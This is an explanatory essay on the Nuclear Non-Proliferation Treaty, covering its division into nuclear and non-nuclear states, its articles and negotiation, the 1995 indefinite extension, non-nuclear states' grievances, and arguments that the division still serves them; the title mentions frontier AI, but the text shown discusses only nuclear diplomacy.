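# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states, the resentment it causes, and what it suggests for a similar bargain over frontier AI

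## How the treaty divides states and what each side promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, share the civil uses of nuclear energy and work towards nuclear disarmament. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Almost every state now belongs to it, in one of two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's place), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states.

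Japan and Brazil are non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan has plants to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and Brazil enriches uranium. The treaty allows both activities as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks civil nuclear programmes, can account for the material. Neither country may turn that material into a warhead, take a warhead from an ally or ask anyone for help in making one. As nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China may keep their warheads. They may not give one away or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to build one, and they have promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty does not limit the size of their arsenals or require them to open their weapons plants to inspectors.

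### What the articles require

The treaty has eleven articles, most of them short. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The ban on assistance names only non-nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may help Britain with its warheads, as it has done since before the treaty existed. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such weapons or control over them, not to make them, and not to seek help in making them. Lawyers still dispute whether stationing American nuclear weapons on the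 territory of NATO allies is consistent with these promises. Washington's position is that it keeps control of the weapons and so transfers nothing. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, calls the problem intractable.

Article III requires inspections only in the non-nuclear-weapon states. Each of them must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all of its "source or special fissionable material" in peaceful use. Source material is chiefly natural uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium. Under this system, called safeguards, a government declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors check these accounts against what they find, using measurements, seals and cameras, to detect any diversion of material from a civil programme to a bomb.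 Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a later and voluntary instrument that gives the agency wider rights of access and information, according to the Fiker Institute's *Nuclear Non Proliferation* (2025).

One paragraph of Article III binds both classes. It bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Nobody inspects the five nuclear-weapon states to check whether they keep this rule or Article I. The legal reference article *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the treaty has no provision for verifying what these states do to prevent proliferation. The five have opened some civil plants to the IAEA, but only under separate voluntary agreements.

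Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and requires those able to help to co-operate in developing civil nuclear energy, with particular regard to poorer regions. It sets no amount of help and creates no fund to pay for it. Article V, now obsolete, dealt with nuclear explosions for engineering works such as excavation. Non-nuclear-weapon states were to receive the benefits at low cost without owning the devices.

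Article VI, a single sentence, applies to every party, Japan and Brazil as well as the five nuclear-weapon states. They undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control, which would abolish conventional forces too. The article sets no deadline and creates no inspectorate. Lawyers disagree about whether it obliges states only to negotiate or also to reach a result.

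Diplomats and scholars use the word "bargain", which does not appear in the treaty, for the exchange they read into Articles II, IV and VI together. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* gives the common version, in which the non-nuclear-weapon states forgo nuclear weapons in return for promises of help with civil nuclear technology and disarmament talks.

Under Article VIII, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference on it. Approval takes a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it. Defence Journal's *Dichotomous Nuclear Division An Exegesis* (2018) notes that the parties amended nothing in the first fifty years, and attributes this to the veto of the five. The parties on the board have the same veto.

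Article X lets any party, in either class, withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council. The article also set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

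### The date of 1 January 1967

The treaty's division of states depends on Article IX(3), which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no state could still qualify by testing a weapon. China was the last to qualify, with its first test in October 1964.

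The cutoff date affected India most visibly. In 1967 India had a civil nuclear programme but no bomb, and its diplomats were taking part in the negotiation. On 18 May 1974 it exploded what it described as a peaceful nuclear device. Article II covers explosive devices whatever their purpose, but India had never joined the treaty and so broke no promise under it. The explosion came more than seven years too late to make India a nuclear-weapon state in the legal sense. If India joined today, it would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, give up its arsenal and put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, is in the same position. Africa Portal (2023) gives both the late tests and the refusal to sign as the reasons neither counts as a nuclear-weapon state.

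The only other way to become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty would be through an amendment to Article IX. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block that, as could any party with a seat on the IAEA board.

### How the text came about

The idea of a treaty came from Ireland. In 1958 the Irish delegation submitted a draft resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons to the United Nations General Assembly but did not press for a vote, according to *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a history of the early proposals. A year later the Assembly adopted an Irish text suggesting that disarmament negotiators consider an agreement, with inspection, to keep the number of nuclear powers from growing. Ireland's Resolution 1665 of 1961 set out the two undertakings that became Articles I and II. States with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them, and states without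 them would not make or acquire them. The resolution did not include the kind of exchange that people now call the bargain.

That idea entered four years later, when the Assembly adopted resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965 (United Nations, *Resolutions adopted by the General Assembly during its Twentieth Session*, 1966). The resolution set five principles for the negotiators. The treaty should have no loopholes, be a step towards disarmament, include workable provisions to make it effective, and leave states free to set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. It should also strike "an acceptable balance" between the duties of states that had nuclear weapons and those that did not. The Assembly commended the efforts of eight countries that belonged to neither Cold War alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt).

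The same eight sat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which drafted the treaty under American and Soviet co-chairmen. France had a seat but did not take it. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) is the fullest account of these talks. Shaker was a member of the Egyptian delegation and wrote from its point of view.

A dispute over West Germany held up the treaty for some time. The United States had been planning a multilateral nuclear force, a fleet that West Germany and other NATO members would own and run together, and the Soviet Union would accept no treaty that allowed it. Shaker dates the change in the American position to talks in Washington in October 1966, when President Johnson and his secretary of state strongly indicated to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States no longer insisted on such a force. Articles I and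 II followed from that understanding, and the two co-chairmen later refused every proposal to alter them.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts, with Article III, on inspections, left blank. The members of Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, wanted to keep inspecting themselves, and the Soviet Union objected that this was not inspection. The agreed wording allows states to conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The Americans received Soviet consent on the morning of 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reopened.

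The non-nuclear states saw a second gap in the August drafts, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, the yearbook chapter on 1967, records their replies. Mexico wanted the declarations on disarmament moved into the body of the treaty. Brazil asked for a firm undertaking by the nuclear powers to halt the arms race. India insisted that the treaty stop the five nuclear powers from making weapons as well as stop everyone else from acquiring them. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member outside the non-aligned group, made the most exact demand, a separate article committing the nuclear powers to specific measures to halt manufacture, cut stocks and finally destroy their weapons. Sweden raised a different inequality and proposed extending safeguards in stages to the nuclear powers' civil plants.

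The draft of 18 January 1968 contained a new Article VI. It met Mexico's request by placing disarmament among the binding articles, but it fell well short of Romania's because it required only negotiation and named no measures. A joint draft of 11 March made the wording slightly more urgent and provided for review conferences at intervals after the first. It left out Sweden's proposal. Shaker judged the gains in the March text "very meagre" compared with the number of amendments delegations had proposed.

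The 25-year limit came about in the same round. The yearbook attributes the proposal for a fixed term to Italy, a NATO member, though accounts of the treaty often credit the non-aligned states. Italy suggested a duration of "X years", with the number to be settled later and automatic renewal for each party that did not give six months' notice of leaving. The co-chairmen rewrote the duration clause in January 1968. In a change from Italy's plan that proved important, the final clause has the parties decide on renewal together, by majority, and no state's membership simply lapses. As 1995 approached, some developing states nevertheless maintained that the treaty would expire by itself. Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the text and the negotiating record.

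Several delegations had also argued that a state renouncing nuclear weapons should have a guarantee against states that kept them. Romania wanted a pledge never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them. The co-chairmen kept this out of the treaty. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom offered a Security Council resolution that referred to Council action if a nuclear-armed aggressor attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party. It passed on 19 June 1968 with ten votes in favour and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining.

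A week earlier the General Assembly had endorsed the treaty itself by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, as the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) records. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. France, one of the five states that the treaty privileged, abstained, as did India, Brazil and Argentina, among others. France and China joined only in 1992, and Brazil in 1998.

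### Members, outsiders and review conferences

*Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, whose inclusion is disputed. North Korea joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1985. In 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other parties did not agree with this reading of Article X, and they have never settled the question among themselves. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

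India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but governments and researchers generally believe it does. South Sudan, independent since 2011, is also outside the treaty but has no nuclear weapons programme. There are therefore nine nuclear-armed states: the five that the treaty recognises, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Every five years or so, the parties meet to review how the treaty is working. Article VIII required one review conference, five years after the treaty came into force, and allowed a majority of parties to call more. The parties have held eleven, from 1975 to 2026, and the pandemic delayed the one due in 2020 until 2022. They hold preparatory meetings in the years between. Each conference lasts about four weeks and has a president from one of the parties. Many states negotiate through blocs, the largest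 of which is the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 mostly developing countries. Delegates spend much of their time drafting an outcome document that assesses each part of the treaty and sets out what the parties should do next.

The treaty has no rule on how a review conference should adopt that document. In practice the parties do it by consensus, so any party, from either class, can block a text by objecting. The first conference, in 1975, adopted a substantive final declaration, as did the 1985 conference, but those of 1980 and 1990 did not, according to *History of the NPT 1975-1995* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament and monitors the meetings.

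The conference can fail to reach consensus without any state formally objecting. In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, went through four versions of a draft, concluded that the conference could not agree, and never put the last one forward for adoption. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that no single state blocked consensus that year, although he considers American demands over Iran a main reason the conference did not reach it.

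A conference that ends without a document does not change the treaty. When the 2026 meeting closed, the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the legal commitments remain in place. The next conference is due in New York in 2031.

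## The case that the nuclear powers broke the bargain

Many non-nuclear-weapon states hold that they have kept their side of the bargain and that the five nuclear-weapon states have not. They say they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and in 1995 agreed to make those duties permanent, while the five kept renewing their arsenals and put off disarmament. Some specialists in the nuclear-armed states agree. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, writes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

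South Africa has pressed the complaint hardest. It is the only country to have built and then dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and it joined the treaty in 1991. At the 2022 review conference, South Africa told the committee on safeguards that for more than fifty years the five nuclear powers had asked others to do more against proliferation "without Nuclear Weapon States delivering on their end of the bargain". The conference failed after Russia alone objected to the final text, but the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO), in its *Statement on the conclusion of the 10th Review Conference* (2022), blamed all five for refusing any tangible progress on earlier promises.

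The harshest remark came on the last evening of the 2015 Review Conference. The United States, Britain and Canada had rejected the draft outcome document over its plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Israel, which is not a member of the treaty, opposed the plan. Acheson (2015), in *Uprising*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, quotes the South African delegation as saying, "There is a sense that the NPT has degenerated into minority rule". The delegation compared this to apartheid, under which the will of the few prevailed whether or not it made moral sense. The comparison also appears in the United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*. South Africa was objecting both to the slow pace of disarmament and to a state outside the treaty expecting members to follow rules that it would not follow itself.

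### The separate grievances

The oldest grievance is that the treaty's duties are unequal. A non-nuclear-weapon state must comply in full from the day it joins, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate and set no date. In May 1995 Malaysia's ambassador supported this complaint with warhead counts, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). The two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads between them, up from 38,700 in 1970, and the other nuclear-weapon states had gone from 400 to almost 1,200. His comparison omits the mid-1980s peak of about 70,000 warheads worldwide, and so hides the steep cuts under way in 1995, but it was accurate about the 25 years as a whole. Even China, one of the five, told the same meeting that the treaty was "unbalanced in certain aspects".

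The argument was much the same at the 2026 review conference. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) quotes the closing American statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Rauf, a former IAEA official and Canadian delegate, is a fierce critic of all five nuclear powers. He also records Malaysia's reply that the nuclear-armed states seemed to be trying to normalise their indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Another delegate called it "simply wrong" for them to expect others to keep non-proliferation duties while they neglected disarmament, according to *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (UN News, 2026). The United States, Russia and China quarrelled over arsenals, testing and Ukraine, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five worked together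 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Ireland, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, said afterwards that the coalition had expected more flexibility from them.

The complaint about inspection is weaker when it is made against the five nuclear powers. Inspectors in Japan check that plutonium is not being diverted to bombs, but diverting it in the United States would not be a breach, because the treaty lets the United States make bombs. Japan still bears the cost and intrusion of inspection while its American competitors mostly do not, which was Sweden's point in the 1960s. The Arab states have a stronger case because they compare themselves with Israel. Egypt argued in 1995 that a permanent treaty would bind the states of the Middle East indefinitely without placing similar obligations on Israel, whose nuclear plants no inspector could enter. Iran has more recently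 complained that the United States and Israel bombed sites under IAEA safeguards.

The five and their allies are most open to criticism over access to technology. Exporters co-ordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which a few governments set up after India's 1974 nuclear explosion and whose members alone set its rules, by consensus. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it placed all its nuclear material under safeguards. In 1995 Iran asked that export controls no longer be "the exclusive domain of a limited group". That year the treaty's parties endorsed the safeguards condition in the Principles and Objectives, and added that the buyer must make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

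India met neither condition. In September 2008, after a three-year campaign by the United States, the suppliers exempted it. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The other eight reactors and the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. Supporters argued that partial inspection of India was better than almost none. But to a country such as Egypt, it looked as though a state could refuse the treaty, test weapons and still buy the fuel that members had earned by renouncing them. The complaint is weaker because some of the countries making it could have blocked the exemption. Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa all belonged to the group in 2008, and each had a veto. Ireland and New Zealand held out for conditions and then gave way.

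The last grievance is about American allies. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are non-nuclear-weapon states, but Rauf estimates that about 100 American nuclear bombs are on their territory, and their own pilots train to drop them. Other allies, such as Japan and Australia, rely on extended deterrence without hosting bombs. Iran and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement regard nuclear sharing as a breach of Articles I and II. NATO governments answer that the American guarantee is the reason Germany has no bomb of its own. That may well be true, but it implies that Germany needs nuclear protection to be safe, and Nigeria or Indonesia can ask why they should manage without it. Reaching Critical Will (2015) reports that South Africa similarly asked what was so special about the security of nuclear-armed states that they needed such weapons.

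### How the treaty became permanent

All these complaints gained force from what happened in 1995, when the treaty's first 25-year term ran out. For once the five nuclear powers needed the other members' votes, because extending the treaty required a majority. The United States, Russia and their allies wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. Indonesia proposed renewable periods of 25 years, arguing that an indefinite extension would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025), a study of American diplomacy at the conference, reports that Venezuela suggested five years.

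South Africa came up with the compromise, as Jean du Preez, a junior diplomat at the time, describes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). On 1 and 2 April 1995, officials briefed the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, on five ways of extending the treaty. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited term, as did most of the Non-Aligned Movement, which South Africa had joined only the year before. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to put at risk, so he decided to support extending it permanently and to attach a set of principles that would carry moral weight. Du Preez and a colleague wrote the first draft of the principles overnight. At the conference it became the starting point for private talks among about 25 delegations, who went through eleven drafts.

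The non-nuclear states received three things in return for permanence:

- **A stronger review process.** The parties would hold preparatory meetings in the three years before each review conference, which would look forward as well as back. Canada's ambassador compared this to visiting the dentist four years out of every five.
- **The Principles and Objectives.** The parties set out a programme that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the final goal. They also called for more nuclear-weapon-free zones and for further steps to assure non-nuclear states against nuclear attack.
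- **The Middle East resolution.** The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a text in favour of a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It urged states outside the treaty to join and accept full safeguards, but did not name Israel, to Jordan's regret.

The Arab states say they agreed to extend the treaty permanently because of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East*. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* similarly says that the parties could not have extended the treaty without a vote if they had not addressed the issue.

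Historians still disagree about whether permanence would have won a free vote. Canada's proposal for it had 111 sponsors by the end, and a majority needed about 90 votes. Du Preez thinks many sponsors would have voted differently, because several delegates told him privately that they had signed without instructions from home. He cites a survey by two campaign groups that found 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional permanence and about 92 that preferred something else or had not decided. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 78 speakers for indefinite extension, only 35 of whom called for it to be unconditional. Counts based on speeches probably understate the final support, since governments were still changing their positions.

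Some states changed position under pressure. Craig and colleagues describe tough messages from President Clinton to Egypt and Mexico, and a pointed reminder from his secretary of state that American aid had just rescued the Mexican economy. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the final week, when his government dropped its opposition, and attributed the change to outside pressure. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the idea of a massive power play by the weapon states simplistic and cynical. The accounts differ most over South Africa. Craig and colleagues stress its need for American investment. Du Preez, who handled the letters that Clinton and Colin Powell had sent to President Mandela, maintains that the letters had no direct influence on Mbeki. He is defending his own delegation's record, but he quotes from the internal papers.

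On 11 May 1995 the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, said that a majority clearly existed for indefinite extension, asked for objections and heard none. Several states then expressed reservations. Malaysia stated "categorically" that there was no consensus, said a secret ballot would have gone the other way, and called the decision a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Nigeria said it could not support permanence but would not stand in the way of the majority. Egypt and Syria also dissented. Iran accepted the result but called it a "conditional indefinite extension", because it considered the promises "part and parcel" of the decision.

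Whether the promises were conditions has been in dispute ever since. Two observers of the conference, Rauf and Johnson, described the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional". Legally, the treaty would continue even if the five ignored the Principles and Objectives entirely. Craig and colleagues therefore conclude that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage for promises that nobody could enforce. Under Indonesia's plan, the five would have faced another decision 25 years later and would have needed progress to show by then. Now that the treaty is permanent, a dissatisfied state can complain, refuse its consent to an outcome document or leave the treaty.

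Du Preez accepts that permanence eroded this leverage but doubts that keeping it would have helped. A 25-year extension would have come up for renewal at the conference that met in 2022, where he thinks agreement might have been impossible. The non-nuclear states would then have been threatening to end a treaty that most of them wanted to keep. Malaysia's own figures add to the doubt, since the warhead total did not fall between 1970 and 1995, even though the five knew that a decision on extension was coming. The leverage may have had some effect, because the five concluded a test-ban treaty in 1996, soon after they had needed votes for extension, but that treaty has never come into force.

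### India and "nuclear apartheid"

At the close of the 1995 conference, Dhanapala promised that the treaty's permanence did not mean "nuclear apartheid between nuclear haves and have-nots". India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to defend the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

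Singh starts from the premise that the security of every state counts equally. The five nuclear powers keep their weapons because they believe deterrence works. If they are right, it should also work for India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and believed that China was now helping Pakistan to build a bomb. If nuclear weapons do not make states safer, the five should give theirs up. India would accept only disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. Singh argues that India could have kept its capability in reserve if the treaty's extension in 1995 had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons. He also extends the charge to allies, writing that states from Vancouver to Vladivostok enjoy nuclear protection, as do Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and that only Africa and southern Asia remain outside.

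The map is wrong in places. Ukraine lies between Vancouver and Vladivostok but had no such guarantee, and Latin American governments had made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal also doubted the account of India's motives, arguing that India was safer from its neighbours in 1998 than it had been ten years earlier, and that the tests betrayed its long-held view of deterrence as "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among India's leaders that the country needed nuclear weapons, together with a public thirst for international recognition.

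If unequal security entitles India to a bomb, it also entitles Egypt and Iran to one, so an objection to nuclear privilege becomes a reason to extend it to more states. Singh headed one part of his essay "Join the Club", whereas South Africa uses the language of apartheid to demand that the nuclear powers disarm. India still called for universal disarmament, but the 2008 exemption met much of its practical complaint by treating India as an exception, which left the two classes as they were.

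### Evidence of resentment beyond speeches

Speeches are a poor measure of resentment because delegates can repeat the same phrases every five years without consequence. Votes are a somewhat better one. In December 1999 the General Assembly adopted a New Agenda Coalition resolution on disarmament by 114 votes to 13, with 39 abstentions. Du Preez notes that at the committee stage every state voting in favour, except Ireland, New Zealand and Sweden, was a member or observer of the Non-Aligned Movement. By the end of the 2015 conference 107 states had signed a pledge to seek the prohibition of nuclear weapons, and 99 have since joined the TPNW. But states can also sign in spite of their resentment, as those on Canada's list in 1995 probably did.

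Refusing a new duty is better evidence, because the state may lose something by refusing. Brazil has not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Its motives are mixed, because it also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and is developing a reactor for a submarine. South Africa is the most outspoken critic of the bargain and has compared it to minority rule, but it is also one of the members more willing to accept new duties, and has had the Additional Protocol in force since 2002.

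### The main reply

Defenders of the treaty reply that, although it is unequal, most of the complainants would be worse off in a world with more nuclear powers. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the treaty's 1995 extension partly to a belief that additional nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort to secure the extension, but dissenters also valued the treaty. Malaysia ended its protest by calling it vital, and Nigeria, which had refused to support making it permanent, called it the cornerstone of non-proliferation. Neither country would gain if its neighbours built bombs.

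The critics accept the point about neighbours but deny that it excuses the five from disarming. The Non-Aligned Movement, in Rauf's summary, argues that its members never agreed to wait until the great powers felt secure enough to disarm. South Africa adds that the treaty cannot achieve its purpose if it serves the security of only some states. The existing arsenals endanger states that have none, and stopping another country from building a bomb does not reduce that danger.

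The reply is sound on fairness, but it leaves the critics with little leverage. As long as the five nuclear powers believe that Malaysia and Nigeria will stay in the treaty for their own protection, they can tolerate the complaints. Du Preez thinks that belief may be wrong, and warns that some states could use their right to withdraw.

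## The case that the division still serves non-nuclear states

Many defenders of the treaty argue that Malaysia and Nigeria are safer without nuclear-armed neighbours. They also see the NPT as primarily a pact among states without nuclear weapons, in which each forgoes the bomb as long as the others do. The five nuclear-weapon states help enforce the pact. The defenders regard disarmament by those five as a separate matter, and think Malaysia would be right to stay in the treaty even if it expected none.

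### What non-nuclear states gain from one another

Japan and South Korea both have large civil nuclear industries, a bitter shared history and the engineers to build a bomb. If either suspected the other of building one, it would have a strong reason to do the same. Safeguards give each some assurance about the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues more generally that every new member should make the others more confident about their neighbours, and so more secure in their own decision to go without nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2014) bases a theory of compliance on the same exchange, in which governments forgo something because others do too. They judge from a regime's past performance whether it will keep working, and he expects this record to matter most where reciprocity is most important.

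The treaty's history partly supports this reading. Ireland's 1961 resolution called for restraint without offering disarmament in exchange. Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer than Ireland to see the danger. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation envoy, attributes the Johnson administration's change of mind about sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies to alarm at China's 1964 test. Soviet leaders wanted West Germany and Japan to remain without nuclear weapons. Poland and the Philippines, which German and Japanese armies had occupied twenty years earlier, had at least as much reason to want that.

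This explains the superpowers' motives better than those of Mexico or Romania. Both countries stood to gain from their neighbours' restraint and still asked for binding language on disarmament, so they evidently did not think that restraint was enough in return for their own. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) study likewise argues that such a wide variety of states would not have accepted restraint without bargains. Even Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister of Canada, a close American ally, called the exchange of restraint for eventual disarmament the treaty's fundamental bargain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2000).

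Defenders point out that far fewer states have the bomb than governments once feared. Allison (2015) recalls in *A Nuclear Nightmare, Averted* that policymakers in the early 1960s expected at least fifteen to twenty nuclear-armed states as early as the 1970s. There are nine today, although more than thirty states have explored getting a bomb. Allison gives the treaty much of the credit. The failed forecast is weak evidence for that, since the forecasters may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, and statistical studies of the treaty's effect disagree. The case for keeping the number low does not depend on whether the treaty deserves the credit. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, warns in the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Deterring the next nuclear arms race* that with "20 or 30 fingers on the nuclear button" somebody would be much more likely to press it. He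 was talking about American security, but fallout and famine from a nuclear war would also reach countries that took no part in it.

The nuclear-weapon states say much the same in public. After the 2026 review conference failed, Russia's foreign ministry said the treaty was still needed and remained a cornerstone of international security, according to *Обзор, да и только* in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant. The American delegation used part of its closing speech to call Iran a "prolific treaty violator", according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). If the treaty is mainly a pact among non-nuclear states, a member that cheats harms them more than a nuclear power that keeps its arsenal, and Iran's neighbours have the most to fear.

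Governments that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons have an obvious reason to praise it. Francis Gavin, a historian of American strategy, argues that the United States opposes the spread of nuclear weapons to protect its own interests and that any benefit to others is a by-product. Craig and colleagues go further and write that in 1995 Washington "seized control" of the non-proliferation regime. Both may be right, and the security argument could still hold, because Nigeria can benefit from a policy that Washington adopted for selfish reasons. The praise from Nigeria and Malaysia is better evidence that the treaty serves non-nuclear states, because both had just lost the argument over its extension.

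A commentary by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, makes the boldest version of the claim, arguing that most states do not regard nuclear restraint as a painful sacrifice. Some did in the 1960s, and the German minister Franz Josef Strauss was intensely hostile to the treaty. Germany has since built its security and its industry without a bomb, and no recent German government has proposed leaving the treaty.

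### Coe and Vaynman's model of superpower collusion

Mutual restraint does not explain why the few governments that badly want a bomb go without one. If one of them built a bomb, its neighbours would have to reconsider their own restraint. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) addresses this problem with a game-theoretic model. The model combines two rival explanations of the treaty, one as a grand bargain that states join willingly and the other as a cartel that the superpowers impose on everyone else.

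Their "grand bargain" differs from the exchange of restraint for disarmament that South African diplomats have in mind. Julia Macdonald, who reviewed the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), explains that in the model most states comply because they prefer the result to a world full of nuclear powers. In outline, the assumptions are:

- Most states would rather go without a bomb, provided that others do too, than live among many nuclear powers.
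- A few states, the "spoilers", want a bomb whatever the wider consequences.
- Stopping a spoiler is expensive for a superpower, whether it uses sanctions, threats or inducements.
- Each superpower fears that the other will exploit its restraint.

The last assumption is the reason for the word "collusion". If the United States had forced West Germany to renounce the bomb in the 1960s while the Soviet Union let Poland build one, NATO would have been weaker relative to the Warsaw Pact. Each superpower therefore had reason to restrain its own allies only if the other did the same. Acting together also let them share the work of restraining states outside both alliances.

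The willing states and the superpowers depend on each other. South Korea can safely go without a bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop North Korea and others from getting one. Hal Brands, another reviewer, considers this expectation crucial, because a state that abstains must believe that abstaining will not leave it worse off than its peers. The superpowers, in turn, can stop spoilers only if there are few of them. Coercing three is a burden, but coercing twenty would be beyond anyone's means, and states that had been content to abstain would start to protect themselves.

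Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to bear the burden of preventing proliferation to their early experience with nuclear allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, and China quarrelled openly with Moscow around the time of its first test. Coe and Vaynman document how the two superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the NPT. They then test their theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and find support for its predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

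The historian Leopoldo Nuti, also writing in the forum, rejects their account of the origins. In his view, Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other and wanted to stabilise Europe. His objection doesn't undermine the mechanism, since shared burdens and a small number of spoilers would matter whatever led the two sides to cooperate. But if the collusion grew out of a nuclear stalemate in Europe and a common fear of Germany, Washington and Beijing have less reason to repeat it.

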